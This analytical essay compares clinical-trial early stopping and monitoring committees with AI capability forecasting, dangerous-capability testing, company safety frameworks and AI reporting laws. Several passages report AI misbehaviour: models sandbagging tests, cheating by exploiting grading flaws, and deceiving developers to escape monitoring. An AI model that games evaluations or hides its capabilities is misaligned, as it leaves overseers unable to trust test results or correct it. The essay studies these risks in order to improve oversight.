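Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, but researchers disagree about how much. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a 2005 review by Montori and colleagues of 143 such trials. On average, they had recruited 63% of the planned participants. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The median reduction in risk was 47%, which is larger than most treatments achieve. Reported effects were larger in trials with fewer events.

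That review did not show what the same treatments achieved in trials that ran to the end. Some of the same researchers therefore planned a comparison, described in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*. They suspected that committees often stop trials at a "random high", when luck has made a treatment look better than it is.

In a 2010 paper, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 truncated trials with 424 completed trials that asked the same questions. On average, the relative risk in the truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, a truncated trial would typically report a cut of about 43%. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and it persisted in trials with a formal stopping rule.

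Statisticians objected that the completed trials were a biased standard of comparison. Trials that by chance have very good early results are likely to stop, so the trials that reach the end disproportionately had less lucky early results. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, used theory and simulation to study how an estimate changes when a reviewer leaves out the trials that stopped early.

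For example, suppose 1,000 identical trials test a drug that lowers the death rate by 4 percentage points. Each trial has about a 90% chance of detecting this benefit, and each has a single interim analysis halfway through, with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. About 307 of the trials will stop at that analysis, with an average estimated benefit of 6.0 points. The average for the other 693 will be about 3.6. The trials that stop early will therefore overestimate the drug's benefit by about half, on average.

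Pooling all 1,000 trials gives the correct average benefit of 4 points, if each truncated trial counts half as much as a completed one because it is half the size. Leaving out the truncated trials makes the drug look less effective than it is.

The statisticians are therefore right that Bassler's comparison overstates the problem and that reviewers shouldn't simply discard truncated trials. But the truncated trials in this example still exaggerate the benefit by half, and a doctor may have only one trial to go on. The exaggeration will usually be worse if very effective drugs are rare, because a very large early benefit is then more likely to be luck. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, accounted for this by simulating a million trials and assuming that 1% of drugs had an effect like warfarin's, a powerful blood thinner.

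Pooling also helps only if other trials exist. Researchers may be reluctant to start or continue a trial once another has announced success, and *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* investigates how often they still start or continue one. It also notes that reports of trials stopped early often left out important information about that decision.

The same kind of luck can affect a warning. If an AI developer pauses work whenever a noisy test gives an alarming score, the scores that trigger pauses will tend to be too high. The developer therefore has good reason to repeat the test, but not necessarily to wait for the second result before pausing.

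### Whether committees make trials safer

The main gap in the case for monitoring committees is that none of these studies provides controlled evidence that participants are safer in trials with a committee than in similar trials without one.

Simply comparing trials with and without committees can't show what effect the committees have. Among the children's trials that posted safety results, 11% of those with a committee reported at least one death, compared with 2.5% of those without. The rates differed because sponsors had set up committees for trials of sicker patients and riskier treatments, where deaths were more likely from the start.

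Figures on early stopping have the same weakness. In CTTI's count of mid- and late-stage trials from 2007 to 2013, 21% of trials with a committee ended early, compared with 12% of those without. The committees may have noticed problems that others would have missed, or their trials may have had more problems. Trials also end early for reasons unrelated to their results, most often a shortage of volunteers. Among children's trials that ended early, 16% of those with a committee stopped because of the trial's own data, compared with 7% of those without.

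By these figures, fewer than 1% of the children's trials with a committee had halted because of their data. Some people in CTTI's focus groups thought that committees were overused, partly because they so rarely change a trial. But rare interventions can still make committees worthwhile if they prevent many deaths, as in CAST. A committee may also change a sponsor's behavior without recommending a stop, which counts of halted trials would not capture.

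In 2005 Grant and colleagues listed how committees work and which trials need one as subjects for further research. A fair test could randomly assign moderate-risk trials to an independent committee or the sponsor's own safety group, then compare the harm to participants. It would need thousands of trials if so few trials stop because of their data. Ethics boards would probably not allow it for the most dangerous treatments, where a committee is likely to matter most.

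## Measurement studies: whether a jump in AI capability can be forecast and detected

An AI developer has no placebo group to compare a new model against. The nearest substitute is a forecast of the model's capabilities, so setting an alarm level in advance requires knowing how far off researchers' forecasts usually are.

### Why loss is easier to predict than skills

Forecasts work best for loss, the quantity that training directly reduces. In pretraining, the first stage of a training run, a model guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

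Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, estimated that

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of training tokens. When N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, the loss is 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing power lowers it only to 1.75. A 2024 replication found different constants but the same general shape.

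OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how staff successfully predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. They also predicted how often it would solve a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning test, where larger models had been doing steadily worse, GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the decline.

A scaling law also assumes that developers keep using the same methods, but they rarely do. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year. Changing some of the statistical assumptions could alter some estimates nearly tenfold.

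Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know what the model will be able to do. Suppose a hacking task takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins it. If the error rate per step halves with each new model, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the share of tasks completed rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21%, 47% and 69%. The first model looks harmless and the fourth succeeds about half the time, although the underlying skill improved at a constant rate.

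Researchers argued about such jumps for several years. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size.

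Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for almost correct sums, arithmetic scores rose smoothly.

Later work partly supported both sides. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps can be predicted. They gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when models without that training would acquire it. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power, so it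 gives useful but limited advance warning.

Partial-credit scoring makes forecasts better, but a capability threshold should probably depend on complete successes, because an attack that almost works does little damage.

### Calculating a surprise

One can express a capability surprise as a number:

surprise = (result − forecast) / usual error

The usual error is how far the same forecasting method has typically missed in the past. The formula resembles a trial's z-score, but the usual error is estimated from a record of earlier forecasts, which may be short.

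The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, offers a public example. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), reported that the model scored a record 174, which beat the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

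How surprising was 174? The table shows three answers, calculated from Epoch AI's data as they stood on 1 September.

| Forecast for 9 November | Expected score | Gap | Usual error | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line, with past scatter around it | 167.9 | 6.1 | 1.2 | about 5 |
| Trend line, with Epoch AI's full prediction range | 167.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Previous record plus two months of progress | 171.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

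The first answer exaggerates the surprise. It calculates the usual error from how far the 13 earlier record-holders fell from the line, but Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, so it was bound to pass close to them and make the usual error look too small.

Epoch AI's prediction range also allows for uncertainty in the line and in the scores. For 9 November it ran from about 164 to 174 and had a 90% chance of containing the next record. Fable 5.2 was at the very top, where a result should fall about one time in 20. (If the errors follow a bell curve, the upper half of the range is 1.645 times the usual error, which gives the 3.7.)

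The last row starts from Astra's 169 and assumes Astra set its record about two months earlier. The same rule was off by about 1.5 points for the 12 previous changes of record.

So Fable 5.2 did better than expected, but not far better by either of the fairer methods. Before calling the gap a surprise, we would also have to check that the forecast and the result are on the same scale. Lee gave Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three fewer than it had in November. If Epoch AI's recalculation raised all the top scores by three points, it would account for about half of the six-point gap.

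Whether a score is surprising also depends on the trend used to forecast it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, pointed out that the industry's trend after 2024 was largely OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up later, near the end of 2025, and was then faster than OpenAI's. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose from 150.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 the following June, a rate of about 23 points a year. At that rate Fable 5.2 should have scored about 172, which narrows the gap with its actual score of 174 to two points. Two models are too few for a reliable trend, but Anthropic's staff would have had many more data points, including unreleased models. They may have expected 174, in which case the score was not a capability surprise, because the term refers to the developer's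 own forecast.

Companies release dozens of models a year and test each one in many ways, so a few results will beat their forecasts by luck. The developer should name the tests that count before it sees any scores, just as researchers name a clinical trial's main outcome in advance.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

A larger break from trend appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times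 as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards.

Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow down, because each increase in computing power improves models less than the one before. Many observers had also expected little from pretraining. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) discussed reports that pretraining was giving unsatisfying returns, and noted that the models with the largest known pretraining runs did not seem much better than models that used far less computing power.

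The cause of the break is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall is a one-off catch-up. Another possible explanation is that AI systems are speeding up AI research, which could produce a lasting acceleration. Both explanations fit the existing data but imply different forecasts for the next model, and a few months of data can't show which is right.

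The same question arose at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) summarises METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which METR guessed was mostly because of help from AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump followed by a more modest acceleration matched the points quite well. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

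Loss and test scores also diverge. Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report written largely by AI, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from thinking at length can score higher than its loss would suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without any change in its pretraining loss.

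Comparing loss between companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and the second looks much better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to measure loss on the same text.

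Loss still has an advantage over computing power as an early warning, because it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. Tenobrus of METR makes this point in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). However, loss doesn't show which skills are about to appear. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits he doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

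### Tests that go from near zero to near perfect

Scores on individual tests can change much faster than a general index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's fourth tier, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that Fable 5, which Anthropic released about half a year later, scored 88%.

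This jump is roughly what one would expect from the index. Epoch AI assumes that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, with slow gains at both ends and fast ones in the middle. The two Claude models, which scored 10% and 88%, were 12.5 index points apart. A curve through those two scores reaches 50% at an index score of about 156.5. It predicts about 67% for GPT-5.5, which has an index score of 158.7 and actually scored about 75% on the test. Near the middle of this curve, an error of two index points changes the predicted test score by about 16 percentage points. Forecasters can therefore predict the index well and still be badly wrong about a particular skill.

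Scores on a new test are harder to forecast because nobody knows at what point they will rise steeply. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI agents learn to handle unfamiliar interactive environments, which are somewhat like small video games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. Claude Opus 5 easily took the lead in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 79% by November. ARC Prize also verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

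The formula can't be used to judge whether this was an enormous surprise, because it divides by the usual forecast error and there were no earlier forecasts for ARC-AGI-3. FrontierMath had gone from under 10% to 88% within months, so a forecaster who used it as a guide might have thought a rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 quite likely. A developer that invents a new test for a dangerous skill will also have no earlier forecasts for it. It could first try the test on several older models to find out where on the curve they lie.

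### Why a score can be wrong

A test shows only what a model did under certain conditions. Weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to get a model to do its best, can make a dangerous model look safe. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. A developer that switched from the first setup to the second between tests could have reported a jump of about 30 points in a model that had not changed. A forecast should therefore specify the tools, number of attempts and computing power the model will get.

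The test setup can even determine whether a trend accelerates. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found that three of four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training may not have prepared models for those conditions.

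Safeguards can also lower scores. When outside evaluators tested Fable 5, its filters blocked some of their questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators differed in whether they counted these as failures or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded such a handover on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index. A low score caused by the filters doesn't show that the model lacks the skill being tested, and anyone who steals the model or gets around the filters may be able to use that skill.

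Other errors push scores up. The test questions, or discussions of them, may be in the training data. Developers also sometimes train models for a particular test, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Models may also cheat, for example by finding a flaw in the grading program. These errors are less dangerous for a committee than weak elicitation because they lead to false alarms, but a committee that raises too many false alarms will lose its influence.

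A test also stops being informative once models have nearly mastered it. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. On the curve above, a gain of five index points would raise a model's score from 50% to 84%, but would raise Astra's only to 99.5%. Evaluators need harder tests each year, and every new test starts without a record of forecasts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

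Perhaps the most worrying possibility is that a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident in the results. This method depends on models writing down what they are thinking and on the developer answering truthfully. Pachocki expects newer models to become better at noticing when they are being tested, so a reassuring score may be weaker evidence in future than it was for GPT-5.

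### Testing the same model again and again

A developer that tests every checkpoint has the same problem as a monitoring committee that looks at its data repeatedly, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the developer forecasts that a model will turn 20% of a large set of software flaws into working attacks, and evaluators test the model on 20 flaws picked at random. If the forecast is right, the chance of nine or more successes is about 1%. In a single test, that result would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low, but over 50 weekly tests the chance of getting it at least once is up to 40% even if the forecast is right. Methods that allow unlimited looks, such as e-values, could keep the overall rate of false alarms low and let the evaluators stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

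These methods account only for luck in which flaws the evaluators pick and how the model happens to perform. They can't correct a bad forecast, and neither can testing 200 flaws instead of 20, which would only reduce the role of luck. If past forecasts were often wrong by 15 percentage points, the true rate could easily be 35%, and then nine or more successes would occur about 24% of the time. The flaws may also resemble one another, so a model that learns one trick may solve eight of them at once.

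### From a score to a danger

Even an accurate capability score does not measure harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a risk source as something that can give rise to risk. A capability is a risk source in this sense. How much harm follows depends on who can use the model, what they want, and how well their targets can defend themselves. In a clinical trial, by contrast, a committee that counts deaths correctly has directly measured the harm it wants to prevent.

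General scores may not predict useful work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on hand-graded tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Similarly, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it on software engineering. A committee that watched only the index could miss a sharp rise in one dangerous skill, or raise an alarm about a model that had mainly improved at mathematics.

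Tests of specific dangers come closer to measuring risk. OpenAI's test on flaws in Chrome counted working attacks on real software, which is much more informative about hacking than a mathematics score. The test didn't measure how many people would try such attacks or how quickly browser makers could repair the flaws. Experts on security and crime would have to estimate both, and their estimates will be less exact than the test score.

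## Company policies, laws and proposals: who must be told, and who can order a pause

Suppose an evaluator finds that a half-trained model can break into well-defended computer systems, months before anyone at the company expected it to. The company's own safety framework mostly determines what happens next. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development.

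Such conditions are useful only if the evaluator's result reaches someone who can apply them. At the leading companies, that person is usually the chief executive.

### OpenAI: an advisory group below the chief executive

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have become dangerous. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts.

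The group then sends its recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has named, who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can act without waiting for its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The directors are the first people in the escalation process who don't report to the chief executive, but they depend largely on the company's leaders for information.

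The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The group weighs test scores alongside all the other evidence, so no score alone determines whether a model is Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The framework does not require any particular pause in that situation.

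OpenAI routinely tests models before release, but the framework also commits it to testing a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. This commitment may not cover a capability surprise, since the forecasts will have missed it. The framework does cover small updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and staff can ask the advisory group to handle an urgent risk on a "fast track". But it sets no deadline for the fast track, so a decision on the evaluator's report could take a day or a month under the rules.

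### Anthropic: a pledge to pause, and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

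The company's reason was competition. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

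Karnofsky is right about the old text, so the original pledge was weaker than many people thought. But employees and outsiders could still have complained if Anthropic didn't do what it had pledged, and the new policy gives them less basis for doing so.

Anthropic now promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all the leading competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has fallen behind their standard of safety. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

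Both promises apply only to models that meet Anthropic's definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubled speed means two years of progress in one. If better methods and bigger computers would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubled speed would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

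The evaluator's discovery would therefore not trigger either promise by itself. None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically about hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research.

Even the research threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's equivalent, its Critical threshold for self-improvement, is much higher. It requires either an AI researcher better than any human, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. In October 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

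At Anthropic, the evaluator's result would go to the experts who write the company's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, approve each report and decide whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

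A faster rule covers some models Anthropic uses internally. If the company determines that such a model poses significantly more risk of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be well after the first worrying test. A drug company's duty to report suspected side effects has the same weakness.

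Employees who think managers are ignoring the result can also report a suspected breach of the policy. They can do so anonymously and choose who receives the report, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. But this procedure covers only breaches, and a model can become alarmingly capable while everyone follows the policy.

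### Google DeepMind: an alarm set below the danger level

Google DeepMind bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels. To set each level, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The September 2025 version of the framework covers misuse, automated AI research and models that resist human control.

The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels. A model that reaches an alert threshold is not yet considered dangerous, but staff must examine how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. This is a sensible precaution against slow progress, though a model that improves suddenly could pass both the alert threshold and the critical level between two tests.

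Bodies within Google decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments but does not commit to doing so.

### How the companies' arrangements compare

The table compares the people on these routes with a trial's monitoring committee.

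| Who reviews the finding | Independence | What they see | Power | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | None, leadership appoints it | Test results and safeguards | Advises | None |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Partial | Reports from leadership | Can reverse decisions | None |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | Everything | Decide | Every 3–6 months, with a 30-day rule for some internal models |
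| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Substantial | Risk Reports and briefings | Can request outside review, must approve some reports | "Promptly" after the decision |
| Google DeepMind's internal bodies | None | Test results and safety arguments | Approve release | None |
| A trial's monitoring committee | Substantial | Results that the sponsor hasn't seen | Advises | Scheduled meetings, with extra ones if needed |

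OpenAI's board has more formal power than a trial committee because it can overrule the chief executive, but in practice it is weaker if nobody tells it about the finding. The Trust is closest to a trial committee in independence, but it normally hears about a decision after the chief executive has made it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

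Governance, which includes decision-making and audit, had the widest gap between typical and best practice. The median score was 20%, while the best available practices combined would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. In most frameworks it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause.

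Most of the companies also scored close to zero on searching for risks they had not already named. This is probably the most important result for capability surprises, because evaluators who don't look for unfamiliar dangers will usually find them late or by luck.

These scores call for some caution because several of the researchers work for SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger risk management, and they took their criteria from a model that SaferAI staff had helped design. They also scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewrite, so its top score applies to a policy that has since been replaced.

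### What an outsider with confidential access can find

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in inviting outside criticism. Its policy provides for reviewers to read a nearly complete Risk Report, including material the public can't see, and publish their opinion of it. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or be relatives, partners or housemates of its employees. Their organisation should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. These rules resemble the conflict rules for trial committees. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer, which is stricter than letting the sponsor appoint the committee.

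A full review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outside researchers could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for one at any time. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days.

METR published a review of this kind on 20 October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

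METR's confidential access affected the result of its review. Some of the examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great damage, and much less because of their training or safeguards. A capability surprise would remove that main reason, so METR's agreement is reassuring only while the models remain roughly as capable as METR thought. A new model could change that within weeks.

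The review also came out about three months after the situation it described. That delay is acceptable for a general check on a company's methods, but far too long for the evaluator with the alarming test result. METR had no authority to stop work either. It could publish its criticism and leave Anthropic, its employees and the public to decide how to respond.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice apply to the largest developers now or will soon. All three require companies to report accidents quickly, but they are much less clear about whether companies must report a dangerous ability that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

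| Rule | What the company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California | An incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| California | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | About every three months |
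| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious security breach, such as theft of a model | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU Code | Other serious harm | AI Office | 15 days |

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has begun. The fourth is when a model deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The evaluator's hacking result fits none of these, because the model was following the test's instructions.

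The state might still hear about the result through the quarterly summary, because a model with strong hacking skills can be dangerous inside the company. But if the finding came just after one summary, the state might not hear about it for almost three months. The summary is also the company's own assessment, so the state may read that the risk is under control instead of seeing an evaluator's alarming figure.

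Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A promise in the framework to halt development at a certain threshold therefore becomes, in effect, a legal duty. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, that is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

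The law may also discourage firm promises. A company that writes "we will stop" risks a fine if it doesn't, while one that writes "we may consider stopping" faces little risk, and any company's lawyers will notice the difference. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause, and there is no need to suspect another.

New York's deadline of 72 hours is much shorter than California's 15 days, but both start with an incident, as do the European deadlines. Europe also requires companies that sign the Code to define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies must also update the safety report they gave the AI Office if they have good reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. A surprising test result on a released model could easily meet that condition, but a model still in training usually has no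 report to update.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused, but the AI Act applies to all four if they sell their models in Europe.

### Who can order a company to stop

Neither American state law gives any official the power to order a pause in training. Under California's act, the attorney general can only go to court to seek a fine.

The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the company to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern what a company offers in Europe, so they would be of little use against a training run in Texas for a model that Europeans can't buy yet.

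The AI Act also creates a body that resembles a monitoring committee. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission can then investigate. As in a trial, independent specialists give the warning and someone else decides how to respond. But the panel has no automatic access to a company's unpublished test results, so in the evaluator's case it would probably have no grounds for an alert until the company or an employee came forward.

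Employees may report a danger before their employers have to. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, even if no accident has happened. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them every month on the status of their report.

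The evaluator could therefore lawfully warn the attorney general about a test result that the company itself has no duty to report at once. This is odd because it puts the burden on the person with the most to lose. The protection also covers only people whose job is to deal with such risks, so an engineer in another department who sees the same figures may not be covered. New York's act adds no comparable protection. In Europe, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

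### Washington's voluntary arrangements

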